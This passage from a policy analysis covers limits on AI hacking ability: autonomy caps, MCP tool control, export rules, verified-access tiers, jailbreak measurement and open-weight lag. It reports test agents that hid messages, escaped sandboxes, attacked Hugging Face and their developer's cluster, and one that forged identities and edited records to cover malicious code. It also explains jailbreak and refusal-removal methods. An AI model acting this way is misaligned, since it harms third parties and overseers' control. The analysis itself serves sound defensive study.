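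A developer could try to build a model that works well for an hour and then becomes unreliable, by training it only on short tasks and giving it no practice at recovering from mistakes. Frontier developers have been doing the opposite, because persistence over long periods is "crucial for solving complex tasks", as OpenAI puts it.

AISI's figures give a rough idea of how much progress a developer would give up by restricting a model's autonomy. With a large token budget, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 14 hours on cyber tasks. Limiting a new model to one hour would give up almost four doublings, or about 11 to 19 months of progress if the horizon doubles every three to five months. The horizon for ordinary software work has grown at a similar rate, so customers would lose about as much capability as attackers and could buy a better model from a competitor.

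Attackers could also recover some of the loss by using a harness to keep the notes and the plan, and by having a person check the work occasionally. In the earlier 32-step example, such checks more than tripled the chance of success.

OpenAI has instead tried to train its models to recognise when they should stop. The test its agents were taking in July had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to look for a way out of the test environment when allowed more reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

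Early results suggest that a model can stay within bounds without losing all its persistence. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same test, along with surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. However, the two models differ in many other ways, which may explain some of these results.

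But this kind of training addresses agents that stray from a legitimate goal. When the user's goal is to break into Tarn, an agent that stays on task helps the attacker unless it also refuses the task.

### How MCP connects a model to a tool

Restricting tools first requires knowing who can refuse a connection. With the Model Context Protocol, Tarn's penetration tester would connect a model to a network scanner as follows:

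1. The tester installs an MCP server for the scanner and adds it to the harness's settings.
2. The harness opens a connection to the server, and the two programs agree on a version of the standard and the features they both support.
3. The harness requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs, such as a network address.
4. The harness adds these descriptions to the text it sends to the model.
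5. The model's reply contains a tool call that names the scanner and gives an address.
6. The harness checks the call against its rules, perhaps asks the tester, and forwards it to the server.
7. The server runs the scanner and returns the result, which the harness adds to the record for the model's next turn.

The person who runs the harness can leave the server out at the start, hide a tool in step 4 or reject a call in step 6. The server's operator can require a login or reject addresses outside Tarn's network. A closed model's provider sees the tool descriptions and the model's reply, so it can refuse in step 5. A firewall can block the scanner's traffic.

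Nobody can prevent attackers from using MCP. Anthropic published it under an open-source licence and in December 2025 gave the project to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. That foundation can change future versions, but it can't take back the copies people already have, and it can't block connections between harnesses and servers because they don't pass through it. The operator of a directory of MCP servers can remove a malicious one. This protects people who install servers from that directory, but it doesn't stop attackers from writing their own servers or connecting the tools without MCP.

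### The party that runs the agent

The group GTG-1002 ran the harness and the MCP servers used in its attacks, so only Anthropic, which supplied the model, and the victim, which controlled its own network, could block its actions. A company that only supplies a model can refuse requests, but it can't remove a scanner from somebody else's computer.

A developer that runs the agent on its own servers has much more control. It could offer its best hacking model only through this hosted agent, and let the agent reach only networks that the customer has proved it owns. Tarn's tester could then attack only Tarn's network. This would be far more selective than removing the hacking skill from the model, but Tarn would have to give an outside company a connection to its network, which many organisations would refuse to do.

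Removing individual tools is less effective than it seems because capable models can make substitutes. The Astra models built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. OpenAI describes a more mundane example from training, in which an agent had to publish a post on a practice website and set its "updated" time to a particular value, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent searched its computer, found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time, and training rewarded the result. In July, another agent couldn't make certain requests directly, so it combined several public web services into a substitute and read the answer from a screenshot.

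An agent with a command line can do more than its list of tools suggests, because it can write programs it wasn't given, such as a scanner. Limits on what the agent can reach matter more than limits on which programs it has, since it can't create a network connection by writing code. Even with those limits, it may find a connection that its operators didn't know they had provided.

### Two tests that reached real targets

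This happened in OpenAI's July test. Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with no direct internet access. Some tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the agents use an internal service that fetched and stored software packages. Every agent had the same login for it.

In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on this service, and by May 26 some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. After the agents' activity crashed the service, OpenAI took it offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7. A day later, the agents had a new message board hidden in folder names and had found another way onto the internet.

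About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR (2026). They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories, by OpenAI's count. Most agents already had the right answer to their task, but many believed the test would also check how they had found it. The test did not check this, so continuing the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster before OpenAI noticed on July 19.

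The test lacked several safeguards because it was meant to measure what the models could do. In a later, preliminary experiment, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when OpenAI used its normal Codex harness and instructions. Anyone running an agent can give it such instructions, but an attacker can leave them out.

OpenAI has since redesigned its network so that breaking into one service should not by itself give an agent internet access. It has also removed some shared services, reduced standing permissions and begun monitoring all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. When OpenAI concluded on August 7 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it added stricter limits on the model's network and tool access.

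These changes delayed OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and on August 18 it reported that a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. The largest planned training run did not restart until August 28. A developer can evidently impose strict tool limits on its own agents if it accepts such delays.

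AISI had a different problem in the same month. It had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

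The most serious case involved an open-source project. An agent submitted malicious code to it and made up false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

The agents used a route that AISI had left open, so they had not broken out of its sandbox. Mistakes in some instructions had made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. General security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a test internet access, and is adding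 finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

In both incidents, the way out began with the need to get software, which is ordinary for agents doing technical work. Installing every package in advance would close this route but make the test less realistic and the agent less useful. Simple mistakes can also open a route. Anthropic found four other incidents in which testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, although a faulty setting had connected it.

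### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to restrict hacking tools by law. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States and most of Europe, on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. Each country writes the rules into its own law because the arrangement is not a treaty. In December 2013 the members added intrusion software to the list, largely because companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

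The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract data, alter data or make a program run external instructions. They controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected that this described much of their work. An exploit that proves a flaw is real also makes a program run outside instructions, and a penetration tester's toolkit generates and delivers such exploits. The United States published draft rules in 2015 under which a researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to explain to a software maker in Germany how to exploit its product. Companies with staff in several countries feared they would need licences for internal discussions. After receiving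 hundreds of mostly critical comments, the US government withdrew the draft and went back to the other members to renegotiate.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded tools that only deliver authorised updates. The United States adopted its version in 2021, with a further exception for many legitimate exports. American researchers therefore waited about eight years after the first agreement for rules they could accept.

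The controls also exempt software in the public domain, which includes the open-source scanners and password crackers that GTG-1002 used. The controls are better suited to restricting a company that sells spyware to a foreign government than an attacker who downloads free tools.

### China's draft

China, which is not a member of Wassenaar, proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI technology for finding vulnerabilities would need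 a licence. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) attributes this milder treatment to the technology's use in both defence and attack.

The draft also covers autonomy, which the Wassenaar rules do not. Technology for agents that plan tasks, cooperate and use tools would need a licence above certain thresholds. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the criteria include how deeply an agent can carry out a task and how often it succeeds. Regulators would need a reliable way to measure both, but an agent's success rate can change greatly with its harness and token budget.

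The state-run Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the commerce ministry's argument that attackers could use the malware technology against sensitive systems, and that it could threaten national security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) presents several of the AI controls in the wider draft, including those on frontier models, as primarily a way to protect Chinese intellectual property.

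The draft's exemptions would limit its effect on attackers. The controls would not cover AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, and releasing licensable technology as open source may qualify for automatic approval. This is backwards for security, because an open release is the one export that nobody can later monitor or withdraw. Offering a restricted model through an API would not count as exporting it, while installing it on infrastructure abroad would. That distinction makes more sense, since an API provider can still refuse requests.

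Chinese companies have had to register planned exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, but the controls are not yet in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, still describes them as a proposal. Like the Wassenaar rules, the controls apply to exports, so they would not stop an attacker in China from using a Chinese tool.

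### Which limits pass the four tests

The table applies the earlier tests of selectivity, effectiveness, reach and duration to limits on autonomy and tools.

| Limit | Spares honest users? | Reduces successful attacks? | Which attackers does it reach? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on time, tokens and agents | Poorly, if they run long tasks | Mass campaigns more than single targets | Users of closed models | Until models need fewer tokens |
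| Approval by the user | Partly; it causes delays | No, because attackers approve their own actions | None; it restrains stray agents | As long as people read the requests |
| Monitoring by the provider | Mostly, apart from false alarms | Yes, if it detects an attack early | Users of closed models | Until attackers can switch to an equally good open model |
| Tool and network limits set by whoever runs the agent | Yes, if the limits fit the task | Yes, inside that setting | Only those who use that setting | Until an agent finds a flaw |
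| Export controls | Depends on the exemptions | Probably very little | Foreign buyers of commercial tools | Until the technology is public |

Monitoring is the most effective limit that a model's supplier can impose on customers who run their own agents. It can distinguish, though imperfectly, between an agent repairing a gateway and one breaking into it, which a cap on hours or tokens can't do.

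Caps also become less effective as models become more efficient. If a later model needed half as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra for Zero Energy, its median run would use about 37 million, and a cap of 50 million would no longer stop it. The provider could lower the cap with each new model. That would have little effect on honest customers if they kept giving their agents the same work, but they tend to use better models for longer projects.

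## Restricting who can use a capable model

A provider can also leave a model's skill, autonomy and tools intact and decide who may use them, customer by customer and request by request. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations.

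### Refusals, filters and monitoring

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) argues that no single kind of safeguard is enough to prevent misuse for hacking, so providers combine several. Besides training models to refuse, they check requests and answers with separate software, often a smaller AI model called a classifier. If the software flags a request or answer, the provider can block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or have a person review the account. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8.

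Providers also watch accounts over time. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that this policy is a real drawback with customers.

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, sending stolen data out | Block |
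| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, lateral movement, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs and malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

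Fable 5 could therefore help Tarn's staff investigate an intrusion, but it should refuse to help Tarn's penetration tester carry one out, because it can't reliably tell the tester from an intruder.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose one security request in a thousand is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 10% of the honest ones. Only about one blocked request in a hundred would then come from an attacker, so a provider that closed accounts after a single block would mostly close those of honest customers.

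Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Anthropic's verified users

Project Glasswing avoided this problem by choosing the users first. When it began on April 7, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations by June.

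Anthropic picked the members, so companies outside the group had to persuade it to let them in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described two months of private lobbying. Since October there has been a formal application process with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
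|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

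Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government, and it is moving the Glasswing members into that tier. It forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. Members must let Anthropic retain their data, with some exemptions.

Tarn's own security staff could probably get Defense Access, but its penetration tester could not get Red Team Access if they work alone. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certifications and proof of recent work. It also needs separate approval to serve clients. These rules favour large firms, but they also make it harder to pose as a security company, as GTG-1002's operators did. The operators would now have to document that claim. A government could still arrange the documents through a front company, but doing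 so would take time.

Since August, Anthropic has also let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive findings and suggested repairs but can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This arrangement is more useful to the company that makes Tarn's gateway than to Tarn, which mainly needs to install the repairs.

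### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two levels of special access. Blue is for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red is for penetration testing and advanced vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The table shows what OpenAI offered at the end of November.

| Model | Public | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
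| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

When OpenAI announced Astra, it planned to offer the model's full hacking ability more widely through Blue after a period of early testing, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. Three months later, Blue on its own still did not unlock that ability.

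A test from August helps separate the effects of filters and refusal training. OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. The public version of Sol complied with 1.5% of them. Blue removes the filters around Sol, yet Sol still complied with only 2.0%, because the model itself had learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, complied with 95.0%. The test did not measure whether the answers worked, but it shows that switching off a filter for a trusted customer may achieve very little if the model has also been trained to refuse.

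Verifying users can change whether a strict filter is worth having. Suppose a filter prevents 90% of the harm from misuse but also blocks 20% of the legitimate value, and the legitimate value is ten times the harm. Anderljung and Hazell's two ratios are then 4.5 (the share of harm prevented divided by the share of value blocked) and 0.1 (total harm divided by total value). Their product is 0.45, which is below 1, so the filter does more harm than good. Now suppose verified users get access, so only 5% of the legitimate value is blocked, but a few impostors pass verification and the harm prevented falls to 85%. The product rises to 1.7, and the filter is worth keeping.

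Restricting a model to verified users makes their accounts worth stealing. If 200 organisations each had 75 approved users, and each user had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing control of the account or misusing it, the provider should expect about 15 cases a year. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with hardware security keys since September. Both companies leave the extra access off by default in most business accounts, so an administrator has to grant it to particular teams or projects.

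### How well the safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's test of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.

That is still a high failure rate against someone who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Account monitoring makes a large difference. If OpenAI closed an account after three refused jailbreaks, an attacker would get through before losing the account about 23% of the time with Astra and 79% with Sol. Real attempts are not independent, though, and an attacker who finds a working technique can use it again.

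The most useful jailbreak for an attacker is a universal one, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. A long intrusion needs the model's help at many different stages, so a jailbreak that works at only one of them may not help much. In January this year, Anthropic reported that experts had tested a defence for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. But a month later, AISI developed an automated method that improves a jailbreak using only the model's replies.

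AISI then tested GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

In the next major test, of Fable 5, AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to long agent tasks within days, according to Anthropic documentation cited by CNAS. Anthropic said in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, so AISI's presumably unlocked a narrower range of requests. Together, the tests suggest that a skilled team can usually find some way past the best safeguards within a week. They didn't measure how long an ordinary criminal would need, and the provider would be monitoring that person's use.

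Success rates can also overstate how much help an attacker gets. In January 2026, Riegler and colleagues had five copies of a very small model send 225 jailbreaks each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, asking for help with explosives, phishing and hacking. A person then checked every response that an AI judge had counted as a success.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge: jailbreak succeeded | 60.9% | 40.0% |
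| Human reader: usable harmful content | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge had often mistaken Claude's neatly organised refusals for compliance. A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models, even though one of them had produced nothing usable. The human figures depend on one reader, who kept no record of individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published rubric put Claude's rate between 2% and 12%, but each also rated GPT-4o much worse. Both models are now old, so the lesson is about how to measure jailbreaks. Some of the 8.5% of attempts that Astra did not refuse may also have produced nothing an attacker could use.

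Such tests also may not cover an attacker who never makes an obviously harmful request. A filter that judges each request separately struggles to catch a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests, because the harm lies in the combination. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt described the problem early, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), and pointed out that an attacker can even divide the work among several models, none of which would complete the whole task alone. Providers have responded by looking across requests. Anthropic analyses past use for patterns of misuse, which is one reason it wants to retain data. This can catch a project spread over one account's conversations, but no provider can see the requests an attacker sends to a competitor.

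### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. Within days the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order under export control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

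The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accuses the company of not taking the government's concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replies that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

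On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

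The order was a poor way to keep hacking ability from attackers, because nationality is a weak predictor of whether someone intends to break into a network. As written, it would have let a criminal in Ohio keep access while cutting off a hospital's security team in Leeds, though in practice both lost access. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that companies and governments in allied countries were cut off without warning or contractual remedy, and argues that states must now treat access to foreign models as something another government can revoke.

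### What did the bypass add?

The jailbreak's seriousness depended on how much it let people do that they couldn't already do. Anthropic described the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of leading security experts also argued that less powerful models had the same issue. According to Fox Business, the administration described a far more serious problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities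 of Mythos.

These claims are about different things. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in the report were nothing special. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked, since the report may not show everything the technique can do. To settle that, someone would have to use the technique on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities of that kind. The government has published no evidence that it did, and Amazon declined to discuss the details. Anthropic has the better case on the public record, though it also ran most of the published tests.

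Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with its Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

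The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has produced a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If a jailbreak helps attackers no more than existing tools do, it gets a 0 and the scoring stops.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw, so an attacker could find it without the model.

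The June jailbreak would also score 0 if Anthropic's account of the facts is correct, but near the top of the scale if the administration's is. The scale would not have settled the disagreement, but both sides would have known which experiments to run.

Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools can give each one a low score while the total danger rises, the same drawback Jackson and colleagues saw in comparing new models with existing ones. CNAS proposes similar criteria but also considers whether a jailbreak keeps working over a long agent task or only in a single exchange, which matters for autonomous attacks. It would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency make the assessment, which seems wiser than leaving it to the company whose model was jailbroken.

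### Is restricting the model enough?

Riegler and colleagues treat the June episode as a natural experiment. They argue that the government restricted a model because of a finding about a system, which combined a model, a way of prompting it and a task. Their harness experiment and AgentFlow's results also suggest that hacking ability belongs to the whole system. If so, restricting one model can't contain that ability, because somebody may get it from a weaker model in a better harness. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient.

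Riegler and colleagues want whoever builds the harness to assess what the model and harness can do together. European law already tends to place responsibility on the party that controls or modifies a product, but it has no clear category for this combination. Under the European Commission's guidance, for example, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a harness uses no training compute, so it would not meet that threshold. The proposed duty would fall on testers, companies that build AI systems and others who report or rely on capability figures. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would ignore it, and for that reason still want restrictions on models.

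They also concede that a developer's own tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so it makes sense to limit access until more is known.

Riegler and colleagues accept the objection that restrictions buy time for defenders even if the ability eventually spreads, but they think the time is short. On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had about the same hacking ability. They say that restricting one model may delay particular exploits against particular products but does little to limit the general level of ability available.

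The dates are right, but the useful delay for most criminals was probably longer than 23 days, because the publicly available GPT-5.5 also had safeguards. AISI's experts got past those safeguards in six hours, and a well-funded spy agency might do as well. How much longer the delay lasts for most criminals depends largely on when a comparable open-weight model appears.

Another objection is that keeping the best models away from ordinary attackers leaves those attackers with very little capability, because it takes an expert to build a good harness for a weak model. Riegler and colleagues answer that the policy is aimed at states, organised crime and other persistent groups, which have that expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it.

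The second half of that answer is strong. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies used Cairn, a free harness, and wrote only a few sentences of instructions. But the same case counts against the first half. The hacker needed neither a government's resources nor much visible effort, so a policy that stopped only such attackers would still be worth having. Access to the model also matters more when the harness is free and the instructions are short, because the model is then the part these attackers can't supply themselves.

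## How long restrictions last once weights are public

Account checks, filters and monitoring work only while customers use the model through the provider's servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on a computer the developer can't access. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained in July 2026, the developer can then no longer watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, choose its users or withdraw the model. It can't undo the release either, because people keep copies and share them.

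### What survives release

A model's refusals are built into its weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them. They are easy to remove, though, because refusal training leaves the underlying skill in place. Someone with the weights can train the model a little further until it complies, or edit the weights directly to suppress the refusals. Both methods cost very little compared with training the original model, although they can make it somewhat less capable.

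Many attackers wouldn't need to go even that far. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, had a similar experience. They told GLM-5.3 that their attack was a security exercise and met no refusals from any company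 that hosted the model, including Z.ai (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

Hosting companies matter because the best open-weight models are too big for most people to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most users must rent servers or buy access from a host, which could monitor them. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for the model requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement but exempts internal use. A criminal would ignore the licence anyway. Size is also a temporary obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier's general performance within a year.

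A restriction is most likely to survive release if the model never learned the restricted skill. Moonshot aimed for this when it left security material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. An attacker then has to supply the missing facts or train the model further, which takes suitable data, practice tasks and computing power. A well-equipped lab can do this quickly. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all its gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai announced the two models two months apart. A criminal without a lab would need longer, or could wait for someone else to publish a model trained this way.

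### Measuring the delay

The usefulness of most restrictions on closed models therefore depends on how soon an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI measures this delay by matching an open-weight model to a closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. It compared models on 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, and on its simulated networks. It put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

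Others have used different tests. The US government published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) the same month. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes how Lyptus Research timed ten security professionals and calculated time horizons. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index that combines several cyber benchmarks into one score.

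| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK single tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK single tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| US government tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lyptus time horizons | Open models generally | – | 5.7 months |
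| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind closed models on single tasks and almost 7 months behind on ranges. The gap is probably larger on ranges because they require something that single tasks don't, such as keeping to a plan and recovering from errors, and open-weight models are further behind at it. Irregular's view of Kimi K3 was similar. Small differences compounding over a long attack can't be the reason, because compounding affects the older closed model that GLM-5.2 matches on single tasks just as much. Two models with the same success rate at each step should still tie on the range. The bigger token budget on ranges doesn't explain the gap either, because GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models on single tasks when AISI allowed 20 times as many tokens. But AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range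 lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the persistence to reach it, and it treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

The difference may also be partly due to release dates. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An open-weight model released in June that is as good as Opus 4.6 is 4 months behind, but one that is slightly worse may be matched with Opus 4.5 and count as almost 7 months behind. For the same reason, the fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is only modest evidence that open-weight models are catching up.

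Epoch AI's larger figure comes from an index that uses different tests and a different model, so it isn't evidence that the delay grew between July and October. GLM-5.3's results vary a good deal between tests. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but was behind both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues look mainly at the ability to build complete exploits, and they liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview in that respect. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, so the delay for that ability was less than five months.

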